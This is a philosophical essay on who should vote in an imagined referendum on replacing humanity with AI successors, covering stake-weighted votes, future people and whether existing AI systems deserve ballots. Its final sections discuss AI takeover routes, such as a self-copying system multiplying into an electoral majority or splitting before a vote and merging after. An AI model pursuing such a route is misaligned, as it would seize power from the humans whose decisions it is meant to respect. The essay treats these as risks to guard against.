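Under the weighted rule, a childless man's vote might count for a quarter of his neighbour's because she hopes for grandchildren. He could easily take this as an official judgement that his life matters less. Kolodny, whose ideal is that people should relate as equals, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson object for a similar reason, arguing that unequal votes would create unequal relations between citizens.

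Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, argues that unequal votes are sometimes more just than equal ones. If you and I are equals, my strong interests should count for as much as yours when we decide something together, but that doesn't mean my weak interests should count for as much as your strong ones. In his dissertation, Bengtson compares a doctor with an uneducated man living under the same laws. The doctor could more easily leave the country, so a bad law threatens her control over her life less than it threatens his. The man could complain that giving them equal votes treats her autonomy as more important than his.

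Nobody could escape replacement by leaving the country, so this difference would disappear. But the same reasoning supports a woman who would lose 4 units against a man who would gain 1. She could say that an equal vote treats his comforts as just as important as her hopes for a family. Both of their complaints are about respect, so appealing to respect doesn't by itself settle whether she should have more votes.

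The reason for giving extra votes matters. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he believed they had better judgement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme. They also would not weight adults' votes by moral competence, because being publicly labelled as having low moral status would be humiliating. A weight based on stakes implies nothing about whether someone is clever or good. It also changes from one decision to the next, so the childless man might have a heavier vote than his neighbour on whether to build a road past his house.

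This reduces the insult, but perhaps not by enough. A low stake in humanity's future sounds much worse than a low stake in a bypass. The officials would in effect be telling a voter that his work and friendships depend less on the future than his neighbour's family does. Bengtson allows that other, stronger reasons may favour one vote each overall. One might be that people are more likely to accept a result when they can understand the count and don't suspect anybody of tampering with the weights.

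*Having enough of a say*, by Bengtson and Nielsen, discusses a weaker standard, on which everyone should have enough of a say in politics but not necessarily an equal one. Here the standard might require at least one full vote for every voter, with extra votes for those who have more at stake. The invented referendum already meets that requirement, since nobody has less than 1 unit at stake. It is much less clear whether one vote among billions could ever be enough of a say.

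### Less weight for older voters

Officials can't realistically measure everyone's stake, but they do know people's ages. Older people would live with the consequences of replacement for less time, so age might serve as a rough guide to stakes. *Too old to vote?* quotes a complaint that older voters skewed the Brexit referendum, and a proposed remedy of giving people the vote at sixteen and taking it away at retirement. In the University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, Samuel Moyn suggests the less drastic options of giving extra votes to the young, or to parents to cast on behalf of their children.

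*Age-Weighted Voting?* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) presents the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal to give younger adults more votes. Anyone over 67 would have one vote, people aged 58 to 67 would have two, those aged 48 to 57 three, and younger adults more. The age of the median voter in the United States would fall from 55 to 40. Everyone would still be equal over a whole life, because the old would have had their extra votes when they were young.

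That defence fails for a single referendum. A woman of seventy would get one vote on replacement, and she never had the larger number of votes at twenty because there was no such referendum then. She would have less power over this question than a young voter, with nothing to make up for it.

Age weights would also change the result only if the two sides differed in age. If R's and C's supporters had the same average age, R would keep its 58 per cent among adults. For C to win, its supporters' votes would have to be worth, on average, more than about 1.4 times those of R's supporters. That could happen if most adults who want R are elderly people hoping for better care, and most of those against it are young people hoping for families.

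Gosseries examines two arguments for reducing the weight of old people's votes and finds neither conclusive. One compares old people with citizens who have moved abroad. Many countries give emigrants less voting power, perhaps because future laws at home will affect them less, and old people will also live under future laws for less time. People who will live with a decision may have more reason to be careful about it and may need more protection from other people's choices. Gosseries thinks this argument has some force. But women live longer than men on average, and so do members of some advantaged racial groups, so the same reasoning would give them extra votes.

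His other argument is that some people die young and so have fewer chances to vote, and giving the young more votes would partly make up for this. Gosseries is not convinced, because people need votes to protect themselves only while they are alive. The argument also conflicts with the first one, which justified extra votes for the young on the grounds that they have longer to live.

He adds that giving their votes less weight could damage the self-respect of older people, who often feel excluded already. He would take that risk only if old and young voted very differently, and only if the difference did not come from age itself. If today's young people will think like today's old people when they reach the same age, the old may be a better guide to what the young will eventually want.

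In the referendum, a man of twenty-two who is sure he will never want a family might vote for R and regret it at forty. Older voters have seen many of their friends change their minds about wanting a family, and would be right to mention it. But they have not grown old in a world without young people, so they would be guessing about that as much as he is.

Age also measures only some of the interests that replacement affects. It predicts fairly well how many years someone will spend under R and, for women, how likely they are to have children, but it is a poor guide to whether someone's life's work needs successors. An 80-year-old botanist who has spent fifty years on a seed collection may have more at stake than a 20-year-old student who has not yet found anything she wants to do, but MacAskill's scheme would give the student several times as many votes.

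## Do beings who exist only if one side wins have a say?

Every voter counted so far, including the 8 billion people already alive, is a necessary being, meaning one who will exist whichever option wins. The two largest groups in the invented referendum consist of contingent beings, who will exist under only one of the two options. The 100 billion future humans will live only if C wins, and the 1,000 billion AI successors will exist only if R wins.

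If R wins, no future humans will exist to complain about it. Likewise, if C wins, no AI successors will exist to complain. Children left out of a vote, by contrast, can grow up and object to it. The only contingent beings who will ever look back on the referendum are those whose side won, and they will probably be glad of the result because their lives are worth living. But this would be true whichever side won, so it doesn't help anyone choose between R and C.

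### Can you affect someone by bringing them into existence?

The all-affected principle seems at first to include both groups, since hardly anything could matter more to a being than whether it gets to live. But in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that our political decisions affect future people, at least those who will live several generations from now. He gives this reply to an argument against the principle that he thinks people take for granted without stating it. According to that argument, the principle requires everyone affected by a decision to take part in it, but our political decisions affect future people, who can't take part, so the principle demands the impossible and we should reject it. The usual reply is that somebody could represent future people, but Tännsjö objects that people who don't exist cannot hold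 their representatives to account.

His reason is the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice changes who will exist. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) imagines a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, a disease will kill that child at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But waiting would do nothing for the child she could have now, because a different child would be born instead. As long as forty years of life are worth having, conceiving now isn't worse for anyone.

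Large policies also affect who is born. A cheap energy policy that worsens global warming changes people's lives, including whom they marry and when they conceive. Parfit thought that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born under the other policy. Even people killed by floods that the cheap policy caused could not say it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. The choice between R and C determines who exists much more directly, since R stops future humans from being born and C stops anyone from making the AI successors.

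Tännsjö concludes that we cannot affect distant future people in any ordinary sense. Almost all who will actually live owe their existence to what we decide, so no other decision would have made their lives better. The few necessary beings, who will exist whatever we decide, perhaps in some very isolated place, probably won't feel the effects of our decisions. People who could have lived but never will are not there to be affected. Tännsjö accepts that a person who hides a can of poisoned food could harm whoever finds it generations later, but he thinks such cases have little relevance to politics, because major political decisions change who will be around to suffer from them. On his view, only living people and perhaps their close descendants could have a claim to vote on replacement. Since replacement prevents any more descendants, that leaves the living.

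Critics of Tännsjö have objected that future generations, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not living with our nuclear waste. He replies that anyone with a life worth living must be happy that we disposed of the waste as we did, since otherwise they would not exist. And a group can hardly have a common interest that none of its members has. This seems too quick, because a man can be glad to be alive and still wish that nobody had buried waste under his town, even if he understands the non-identity problem. Tännsjö thinks careless disposal is wrong, but that we have to explain why without appealing to the interests of the people who will live with the waste.

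His view is even harder to accept if the AI successors would have terrible lives. On his account, creating 1,000 billion beings who did nothing but suffer would affect none of them, because never existing would not have improved their situation. Parfit discusses Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Parfit thinks it is enough that Sam's life would be bad for him and his non-existence would not be. We don't also need to say that non-existence would be better for Sam, which sounds odd, as if he would be somewhere enjoying it. Parfit compares this with killing, which harms someone if the rest of their life would have been good, even though being dead isn't a way of being badly off.

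Parfit argues that if creating Sam can be bad for him, then creating someone with a happy life can be good for that person. He calls this an existential benefit. Under his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. This explains why Clare should wait. It also counts against a choice very close to option R, in which everybody chooses to live for a thousand years in exchange for never having children, and human history ends. Nobody is worse off, but Parfit thinks the choice would be wrong because it would do far less good for those who made it than humanity's survival would do for the many people who could have followed.

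Supporters of C should be careful with this argument, because Parfit's case doesn't include AI successors. If such successors can have good lives, R gives existential benefits to ten times as many beings as C does, and the Wide Principle would count in R's favour.

The argument is also better at showing which outcomes are good than at showing who should vote. Parfit agrees that never existing would not be worse for anyone. If the AI successors lost the referendum, none would exist to have their interests harmed, so it is hard to see whom their votes would have protected. Gillerke argues in *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries* that the principles of inclusion support only weak representation for future generations. On this view, we should consider their interests and hear arguments on their behalf, but we need not give them votes or vetoes. This fits Parfit's argument fairly well, because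 a voter can treat the good that R or C would do for contingent beings as a reason to choose it without thinking that those beings have a right to vote.

### Guardian angels

In his chapter of Bowman's volume, Arrhenius works out what would happen if absent beings had votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey had suggested that the electorate as a whole could represent future people, but they didn't explain why it would be a good trustee. Arrhenius gives each possible future person an imaginary guardian angel, who votes for whichever option best serves that person's interests. Living people who cannot vote, such as small children, have angels too. He is describing an ideal, so he doesn't need to explain how this would work in practice.

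A child's angel has an easy task, since the child exists under both options and does better under C. An AI successor's angel has to compare a life with no life at all. Arrhenius therefore asks what he calls the Existential Question: can existing be better or worse for someone than never existing? Philosophers disagree. He first works out what happens if the answer is yes, using six assumptions:

1. Everyone who can vote has a vote weighted by their stake.
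2. Everyone else, including every future person, has a guardian angel whose vote has the weight of that person's stake.
3. A stake is the size of the difference between how well someone fares under one option and under the other, on a scale that allows comparisons between people and has a meaningful zero.
4. If someone exists under only one option, their stake is how well they fare under that option.
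5. Voters and angels choose the option that is best for the person whose interests the vote represents.
6. The option with the larger total weight wins, in every pair of options.

To see what follows, let I(R) and I(C) be how well someone fares under each option. Subtract all the weight for C from all the weight for R. Each necessary being contributes I(R) − I(C) to R's lead, which is negative for someone who prefers C. Each AI successor adds I(R), and each future human subtracts I(C). Collecting the terms gives

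R's lead = (sum of I(R) over everyone who exists under R) − (sum of I(C) over everyone who exists under C).

R therefore wins exactly when total welfare is greater under R. If an AI successor's life would be bad, say worth −20, its angel votes for C with a weight of 20, which reduces R's lead by 20. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem gave a similar result for options in which the same people exist. Arrhenius's extension ranks options of any population size as total utilitarianism does, by the sum of welfare, however many beings share it.

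The extension requires more information about welfare. When the same people exist under both options, officials can add 10 to everyone's welfare score under each option without changing anyone's stake. Once existence counts, they also have to set a zero point, the level of welfare at which a life is no better than no life. This is difficult to decide for human lives and much more difficult for minds that nobody has built.

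### If existing can be better than never existing

Suppose the answer to the Existential Question is yes, so that a life worth 50 gives its owner a stake of 50. Which side wins the referendum then depends on whom the count includes.

| Whose stakes count | Weight for R (billion units) | Weight for C (billion units) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 3.5 | 20 | C |
| Living people and future humans | 3.5 | 5,020 | C |
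| Living people, future humans and AI successors | 50,003.5 | 5,020 | R |

R would win with only about 100.3 billion of the 1,000 billion successors, because each adds 50 units and R has to make up a gap of 5,016.5 billion units. With all 1,000 billion, R would win even if each successor's life were worth only slightly more than 5 units, about a tenth of a future human's life.

Under the same formula, R would win even if each successor's life were worth only 0.1, provided there were a little over 50,000 billion of them. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any large population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Arrhenius shows that his angels would vote for the larger population. Each angel who favors it has very little weight, but enough of them together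 would outvote everyone else, including all the living people who would lose by the change.

Tännsjö had reached much the same point by imagining a choice between 10 billion very happy people and 11 billion other people with lives barely worth living. If every possible person has one vote, the 11 billion win, which seems plainly wrong. If votes are weighted by stake, the 10 billion win, but a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would still outvote them. Some people would respond by giving less weight to lives below a certain standard, and others by counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone badly off. Tännsjö thinks both responses bring in special moral views that don't belong in a method for adding up interests.

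In his unfinished 2017 essay, Parfit said that one version of the Wide Principle helps us to avoid such repugnant conclusions, so existential benefits can count without simply being added together. The weighted majority rule adds the angels' votes, so any alternative to adding benefits would also need a different way of combining those votes.

### If it cannot

Suppose instead that existing can be neither better nor worse than never existing. Contingent beings then have nothing at stake, and their angels' votes have no weight. Only necessary beings decide, so C wins by 20 billion to 3.5 billion. Arrhenius calls this standard Necessitarian Total Utilitarianism, because it ranks options by the total welfare of people who exist under both. Most future people are contingent in most large decisions, so he expects present people would "rule the world".

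That result suits the living, but it is harder to accept in other cases. If everyone could have a thousand years of life by giving up children, every necessary being would gain, and the vote to end human history would be unanimous. If everyone alive stood to gain 1 unit from creating 1,000 billion beings who would suffer terribly, that vote would be unanimous too, because those beings' angels would have no weight to use against it.

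Parfit's view does not fit either answer. He thinks that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. If a being's stake is how much better one option is for it than the other, contingent beings have no stake on his view, and C wins. But Arrhenius's fourth assumption sets a contingent being's stake at how well it fares when it exists. Someone who shared Parfit's view could accept that assumption, and R would then win by 50,003.5 billion to 5,020 billion. So on Parfit's view, the winner depends on whether a stake has to be a comparison between the two options. Democratic theorists defined stakes with living people in mind, and a living person's stake is always such a comparison.

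### Future humans but not AI successors

In the second row of the table, future humans have votes and AI successors don't, and C wins by more than 1,400 to 1. Many people would probably prefer this count. A successionist could just as easily include AI successors and leave out future humans, and R would then win by 50,003.5 billion to 20 billion. Both groups will exist only if one side wins, and the example gives their members equally good lives. Anyone who thinks it is arbitrary to exclude future humans therefore needs a reason why excluding AI successors is not.

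It would be strange if a being's claim to a vote depended on whether the process that would create it was already under way. One possible reason to give future humans a say but not AI successors is that future humans will arrive unless somebody prevents them, while AI successors have to be made. But humans also have to be made, by people who decide to have children. And if births had already stopped everywhere, an AI factory might be running by default, and restarting humanity would need a decision.

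Loyalty to our own kind is a more natural reason. Tännsjö allows for a "standard concern for our close descendants", which he thinks extends to our children, their children and at most one or two more generations. That concern is reasonable, but it belongs to living people. The example already includes it, since an adult loses 4 units partly because she had hoped for grandchildren. To justify giving the grandchildren votes as well, we would have to argue that they have claims of their own and explain why an AI successor with an equally good life has none.

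A better reason to exclude AI successors is that they might not have any interests. A machine without experiences has no welfare for an angel to protect, whereas nobody seriously doubts that future humans would be conscious. But this reason applies only to successors that lack interests, and the invented referendum assumes that its successors have them.

Tännsjö also gives a reason to avoid partial inclusion. If we can't include everyone a decision affects, he writes, we should not assume that including some of the others is the next best option, because it may create a bias in their favour, and it may be better to include none of them. Here, admitting only future humans would create such a bias by giving C an extra 5,000 billion units. Excluding the successors while admitting future humans looks principled only if the exclusion rests on evidence about the successors' minds, and its supporters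 would have to drop it if that evidence changed.

### Counting only harms

Another middle position gives contingent beings a claim only if their lives would be bad. Some theorists interpret the all-affected principle along these lines. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* (Bengtson, 2021) quotes Whelan, who detected "a spirit of defensiveness" in the principle, as though people needed votes only to protect themselves from burdens. Under this position, the suffering successors' angels could vote against creating them, but a happy being's angel would have no vote. Everyone in both contingent groups of the original example has a good life, so if living people's stakes count as before, C wins by 20 billion to 3.5 billion.

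Many people share the intuition behind this, that we have a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. The difference is hard to explain. Parfit considers it fairly plausible that all harms and benefits are comparative, which would mean that no one can gain or lose by coming into existence. He also thinks they could all be intrinsic, so that creating someone can be good or bad for them. But he sees no plausible way to treat harms as intrinsic and benefits as comparative. At most, he says, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them, which is only a difference of degree. Others are still trying to defend a sharper difference. Roussos and Bowman (2021), in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, introduce a paper in which Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell argue that one recent attempt, by the philosopher Frick, is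 inadequate.

Bengtson also argues in his dissertation that if only harm gave people a claim to take part, elderly people could not vote on welfare services that would benefit them, and future people would have no say on climate policy unless their lives would be worse than nothing. He would include people who gain from a decision because taking part protects their interests and lets them govern themselves, but these reasons are weaker for contingent beings. Someone who will never exist has no interests to protect and no self to govern, whether their life would have been good or bad.

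Counting only harms may also fail to help the people most likely to propose it. Suppose every AI successor has a good life but some future humans have wretched ones, worth −50 each. The wretched humans' angels vote for R, and the happy humans' angels have no votes. R needs 16.5 billion more units to tie with C, so it wins if more than 330 million of the 100 billion future humans, about one in 300, would have such lives. A rule that seemed to favour the living would then end the human line for the sake of a small minority, even though the other 99.67 billion people would be glad to live. The rule could also favour an option that ended humanity and put nobody in its place.

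Counting only harms can still be a principled rule, since someone who cares above all about preventing suffering could sincerely accept this result. But anyone who adopts the rule to keep AI successors from outvoting humanity, and drops it once unhappy humans start to count, has chosen it for its result.

### Discounting for uncertainty

Nobody knows whether successors would be conscious or how many there would be, so it may seem reasonable to reduce their angels' weight. Suppose R has some chance of producing 1,000 billion successors with good lives, and otherwise produces machines with no welfare. If the future humans are certain to exist under C, R wins only if that chance is greater than about 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, C wins by 5,020 billion to 5,003.5 billion.

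But future humans are uncertain too. A pandemic or a war might end humanity soon after C won. If C had only a 50 per cent chance of producing its 100 billion people, R would need only about a 5 per cent chance of producing its successors. If both groups were discounted by the same proportion, the living would decide the vote for C only if each contingent being's vote counted for less than about one 2,700th of its full weight. Parfit describes a Two-Tier View, on which effects on people who would not otherwise exist matter, but less than effects on others. Few people who hold such a view can have had so large a discount in mind. Even if contingent beings counted for a tenth as much as living ones, R would win by 5,003.5 billion to 520 billion.

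The true numbers could be far larger than in the example. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite conservative estimates of 100,000 billion expected future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. Giving even small probabilities to space settlement or digital minds raises the estimates to between 10^18 and 10^45. These expected numbers already allow for uncertainty, and they would still leave living voters with almost no influence.

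They would also make the winner depend on the forecast. If C led to 100,000 billion future humans with lives worth 50, and R still led to 1,000 billion successors, C would win by about 100 to 1. If R instead led to 10^18 successors, R would win by about 10,000 to 1. People cannot estimate such numbers with any confidence, so the result would mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions. A discount is principled if the same standard of evidence applies to both groups and nobody adjusts it after seeing the totals, but it still won't reliably leave the decision to people alive today.

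### Does it matter that the living lose control?

With everyone included, living people hold about 0.04 per cent of the total weight, so they could change the result only if the two contingent groups were almost equally matched. If all 8 billion of them opposed R, each would need a stake of more than 5,600 units to block it, which is worth over a hundred whole lives. R would win even if it killed everyone the day after the vote. Each living person would then lose 50 units, which would bring C's total to 5,400 billion units against R's 50,000 billion.

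Arrhenius accepts that this result may look like the opposite of democracy. He says one could treat it as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes the assumptions by showing where they lead, or as a new reason, derived partly from democratic intuitions, to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. If votes should be proportional to stakes, and existing can be better than never existing, then perhaps we should accept the consequences.

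New voters' ability to outvote old ones does not by itself refute the model. The men who could vote in Britain before 1832 were a small minority, and few people now think this gave them a right to exclude everyone else. But the workers and women who later gained the vote needed its protection, because Parliament could tax them, imprison them and send their sons to war whether or not they could vote. The AI successors need no such protection from C, because none of them would exist under it.

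An electorate whose size depends on what each side promises is also suspicious. If R's supporters rewrote their option to create 2,000 billion successors instead of 1,000 billion, they would nearly double R's weight without persuading any living person. C's supporters could respond by promising larger families. In an ordinary election, a party may promise its voters better lives, but it can't win by promising to create more voters. Political theorists worry about politicians who redraw boundaries to suit themselves, and counting beings who exist only if one side wins would let politicians do this without limit.

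So the crowding out of living voters is a serious objection to the model as an account of who should vote. It is a weaker objection to total utilitarianism as a moral view, because a total utilitarian can believe that R is the better outcome and still agree that AI successors have no right to vote for it. The model also adds little support for total utilitarianism. People who find weighted votes fair are usually thinking of neighbours with different amounts to lose. To extend the idea to beings who may never exist, they must already accept Arrhenius's fourth assumption, which a critic of total utilitarianism would reject.

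In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari make a related complaint about proposals for lasting institutions that voters could not abolish. Such institutions would claim their legitimacy from trillions of people who don't exist yet, which they argue is incompatible with democracy.

Arrhenius's principle allows limits on the angels' influence, because it can give someone a veto or a hearing instead of a vote. He thinks this choice needs particular care in decisions about existence. A veto for living people over their own deaths would rule out the violent version of R. A wider veto, covering the freedom to have children, might rule out the peaceful version too. But if each living person had a veto, somebody would always use it and C would be certain to win, so supporters of the veto would have to justify it by something other than that result.

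Tännsjö is a total utilitarian and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, so he doesn't object in principle to the outcome the angels lead to. He still thinks that representing possible people stretches democracy too far. For decisions about the distant future, he would use votes to find the right answer instead of to add up interests. This is the epistemic model of democracy, and it relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With a 51 per cent chance each, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent.

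On this model, nobody needs to vote on behalf of future humans or AI successors, because living voters would consider what would be good for those beings as part of the moral question. Tännsjö thinks the model could also help settle who belongs in an electorate. He suggests that fifteen people picked at random might choose the founders who would draw up a constitution, and might well choose correctly. But the theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If each of the 10,001 voters had only a 49 per cent chance of being right about replacement, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. No one has faced a decision like this before, so we have no past case from which to learn which of the two percentages is closer to the truth.

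## Should AI systems that already exist have a vote?

The AI successors will exist only if R wins, but other AI systems will already be running on polling day and could keep running whichever option wins. Like living humans, they are necessary beings, so nobody can exclude them on the ground that their existence depends on the vote. The invented referendum has so far left them out. When adults and children have one vote each, C leads by 1 billion, so slightly more than 1 billion AI voters for R would reverse the result.

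Existing AI systems would not necessarily vote for R. Under R, the world would go to successors that nobody has built yet, and a system running today might be obsolete among them. A system whose main aim is to help people would eventually have nobody to help under R. In the adults-only count, where R leads by 1 billion, a bloc of the same size could just as easily make C the winner.

### Why being affected or bound is not enough

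Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg discuss AI voters in a chapter of Bowman's volume. The all-affected and all-subjected principles base membership in the demos on whether a decision affects or binds a being. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that this is not enough, because decisions can affect or bind all sorts of things. They say a member must also have patiency, meaning interests that count for their own sake, and agency, meaning the capacity to act on reasons, follow rules and make political judgments.

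Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg want to find the properties that entitle humans to a vote and ask whether a machine could have them, rather than make being human a condition. Some democratic associations already have non-human members, such as towns or companies.

Having goals cannot be what entitles an AI system to a vote. An AI system pursues goals, and a law that restricts its use can interfere with them. The philosopher John Basl calls such interests teleo interests, which a thing has because it is organised towards some end. If teleo interests were enough for a vote, the chess program AlphaZero would have a claim to vote on a ban on computer chess. The same reasoning would give a virus, which is also organised towards an end, a claim to vote on a vaccine against it.

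Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore count only psychological interests, and they compare two standards for having them. The more demanding one is autonomy, the ability to form and pursue plans for one's own life. Kim Angell has proposed a standard of this kind. It would admit a future AI that made its own plans, but exclude small children and some people with intellectual disabilities. It would also imply that political decision-makers may ignore those people's interests altogether, which is much worse than denying them a ballot. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find the less demanding standard, consciousness, more plausible. It covers any being that can feel pleasure or pain, including children, many animals and any AI that has feelings, but not viruses or unfeeling chess programs.

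Those who require sentience for a vote also require agency, because feeling pain does not enable anyone to vote. Supporters of the all-affected principle want people to have influence, which only an agent can use. Supporters of the all-subjected principle want to protect people's freedom, which matters only to a being with interests. A machine that suffered but could not understand a rule would be in much the same position as a mouse. If a machine felt nothing, it would have no interests for a vote to protect, however well it reasoned about justice.

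Requiring both patiency and agency would exclude some humans from the referendum. A newborn, for example, has patiency but not agency. If the agency test excluded all children under ten, R would win even without any votes from AI systems. One could argue for relaxing the test for children because they will acquire agency later and adults can act for them until then. But someone could also speak for an AI system that had feelings but no political judgment, so this argument supports representing such systems as well as children.

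### Three tests of agency

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find three possible agency conditions in the all-subjected principle, because views differ on what a being must be like before a law can bind it.

Legal personhood is the easiest test to meet. Something is a legal person if the law treats it as a holder of rights or duties, as it does companies and some rivers in India and New Zealand. Saudi Arabia has given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, and in 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to create an "electronic personality" for sophisticated AI. By this test, a legislature could add existing AI systems to the electorate by making them legal persons, but it could add rivers in the same way. The test also lets whoever writes the law choose the voters, so a government that favoured R could make a billion chatbots legal persons the week before the referendum.

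Being able to comply with the law is a stricter test, and rivers cannot pass it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of whether self-driving cars could obey Dutch traffic law, which found this surprisingly hard because traffic rules can be vague and can conflict. They were pessimistic about the AI of the time but expected later systems to learn.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg's most demanding test is the capacity to recognise authority. Someone who stops at a red light on an empty road may treat the law itself as a reason to stop, whereas someone who keeps away from a cliff edge is afraid of falling. On this test, a law binds only beings who can believe that they have a duty to obey it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider this a moral capacity, and they are unsure whether any AI will ever have it.

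Many drivers stop at red lights only to avoid a fine, and they are still allowed to vote. Officials presume that adults are able to recognise authority, even if some don't. Presuming the same of AI is risky, because a system that has learned from human writing can sound like someone who respects the law whether or not it does.

### What is known about present systems

In 2022, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg described existing AI as narrow and reported that no system was capable of sophisticated moral reasoning. That description is out of date. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already surpassed every nonhuman animal at language, mathematics and moral argument. They still thought that existing systems had only rudimentary self-reflection and long-term planning, but AI has advanced a great deal since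 then. Doubts about compliance are now less about whether a system can follow a complicated rule than about whether it will do so reliably.

Moral agency is harder to establish. The philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens need two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that artificial persons with both powers could cooperate with humans on fair terms, but this doesn't show that any existing system has them. Talking to a system won't settle the question. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, who directs a programme on minds and ethics at New York University, points out that language models generate text by predicting which word makes sense next, so what they write about justice may not express any view. He would look at how a system works inside, such as whether it has a mechanism that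 broadcasts information to all its parts, which some theories associate with consciousness.

Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to whether a system can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman describe a simple learning program that controls a virtual animal and receives a penalty whenever certain sensors register damage. It could learn to cradle an injured limb and look for virtual painkillers, behaviour that biologists treat as a sign of pain in real animals. The program might still not feel pain. A system's denials are unreliable too. Sebo says that AI companies have trained chatbots not to claim consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimate was that 11.5 per cent of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences.

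An overview on LessWrong, updated in January 2026, concludes that neither cognitive science nor philosophy can yet establish whether present AI systems have mental states that matter morally. It reports that most experts in one survey gave at least even odds that AI with subjective experience could emerge by 2050, but this doesn't imply that any exists today. More research may not bring agreement. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, warns that the dispute could become deep and hard to resolve, because some people will grow attached to AI systems and attribute consciousness to them while others find the idea absurd. Officials would have to decide whether to include AI systems on the electoral roll before the question was settled.

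Given this uncertainty, Sebo would give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, just as drunk driving is wrong even if it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. He and a colleague examined 12 leading theories of consciousness and concluded that only implausibly sceptical assumptions would put the chance of conscious AI by 2030 below one in 1,000. He describes their model as a proof of concept, so the figure isn't a measurement. A small chance that a system can suffer is a good reason not to be cruel to it, but a much weaker reason to let it help decide everyone else's future.

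### Reasons to include them and reasons to wait

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and social rules govern her life, but she can't vote or own property. The company that made her prevents her from developing political opinions to avoid annoying any of its users. People would readily call it an injustice if a human were in Emma's position.

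What humans and AI systems are made of is a poor reason to treat them differently. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They ask whether privileging humans over such beings would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also question defending these privileges as loyalty to one's own community, since an AI assistant could be more closely involved in our lives than a human stranger on the other side of the globe. All those strangers have votes in the referendum.

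AI systems might vote better than humans do. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions AI should have voting power, and considers whether it could take in more information than human voters and avoid some of their biases. Lebrun notes that people already accept AI judgments in aviation and medicine. But everyone agrees that planes should land safely and patients should recover, while people disagree about whether AI should replace humanity. Lebrun also considers the objection that people who make political decisions must justify them and be open to removal. This objection is strong against an AI president but weak against an AI voter, because human voters don't have to justify their votes and nobody can remove them.

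A better reason for leaving AI systems out of this vote is that a later electorate, with any AI persons included, could reverse C but not R. If officials wrongly include a billion programs that feel nothing and R wins, the human line ends because of votes that protected nobody's interests. Emma is imaginary, and no one has shown that any existing system resembles her in the ways that matter, so waiting seems justified on present evidence.

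People have told most excluded groups the same thing. Existing voters would judge whether the evidence was good enough, and a larger electorate would dilute their votes. Goodin suggests this dilution is why voters so often resist extending the franchise. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* also estimated public opinion ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. Their median estimates were that 60 per cent of citizens would believe such minds existed and 50 per cent would favour basic protection from harm, but only 30 per cent would support further civil rights. A conscious AI might therefore wait a long time for a vote after most people had accepted that it was conscious.

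AI systems could be denied a vote on replacement and still have other rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote on replacement is an obvious example, because a large enough bloc of AI voters could legally hand the world to AI.

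### How many voters is one AI system?

A company can run one trained model as a million separate instances at once, each in a different conversation, and it is unclear whether that would make one voter or a million. The question doesn't arise with humans because each person has one body for life. *Artificial Persons* points out that "one person, one vote" depends on this. If a system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies, it could split into a million before a referendum and merge again after voting, and there may be no clear answer about how many persons it contains.

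Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share some rights and responsibilities, since two new copies can have more in common than a 70-year-old has with her 20-year-old self. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that their proposals still sound like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights adapted to new circumstances, and that the declaration's basic categories will not survive advanced AI. That may be right, but a referendum still needs some unit to count.

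The choice of what to count could easily decide the result. If a single AI system doubled its numbers every day, there would be 1,073,741,824 systems after thirty days, enough to overturn C's lead. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would give political control to digital minds once they had copied themselves into an enormous majority.

Sebo raises the possibility of giving less weight to beings that are less likely to matter. If each AI system had a one-in-1,000 chance of being conscious and therefore one thousandth of a vote, R would need more than 1,000 billion of them, which takes only ten more doublings than if each had a full vote. Identical copies are presumably either all conscious or all not, so there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the systems casting the deciding votes was conscious.

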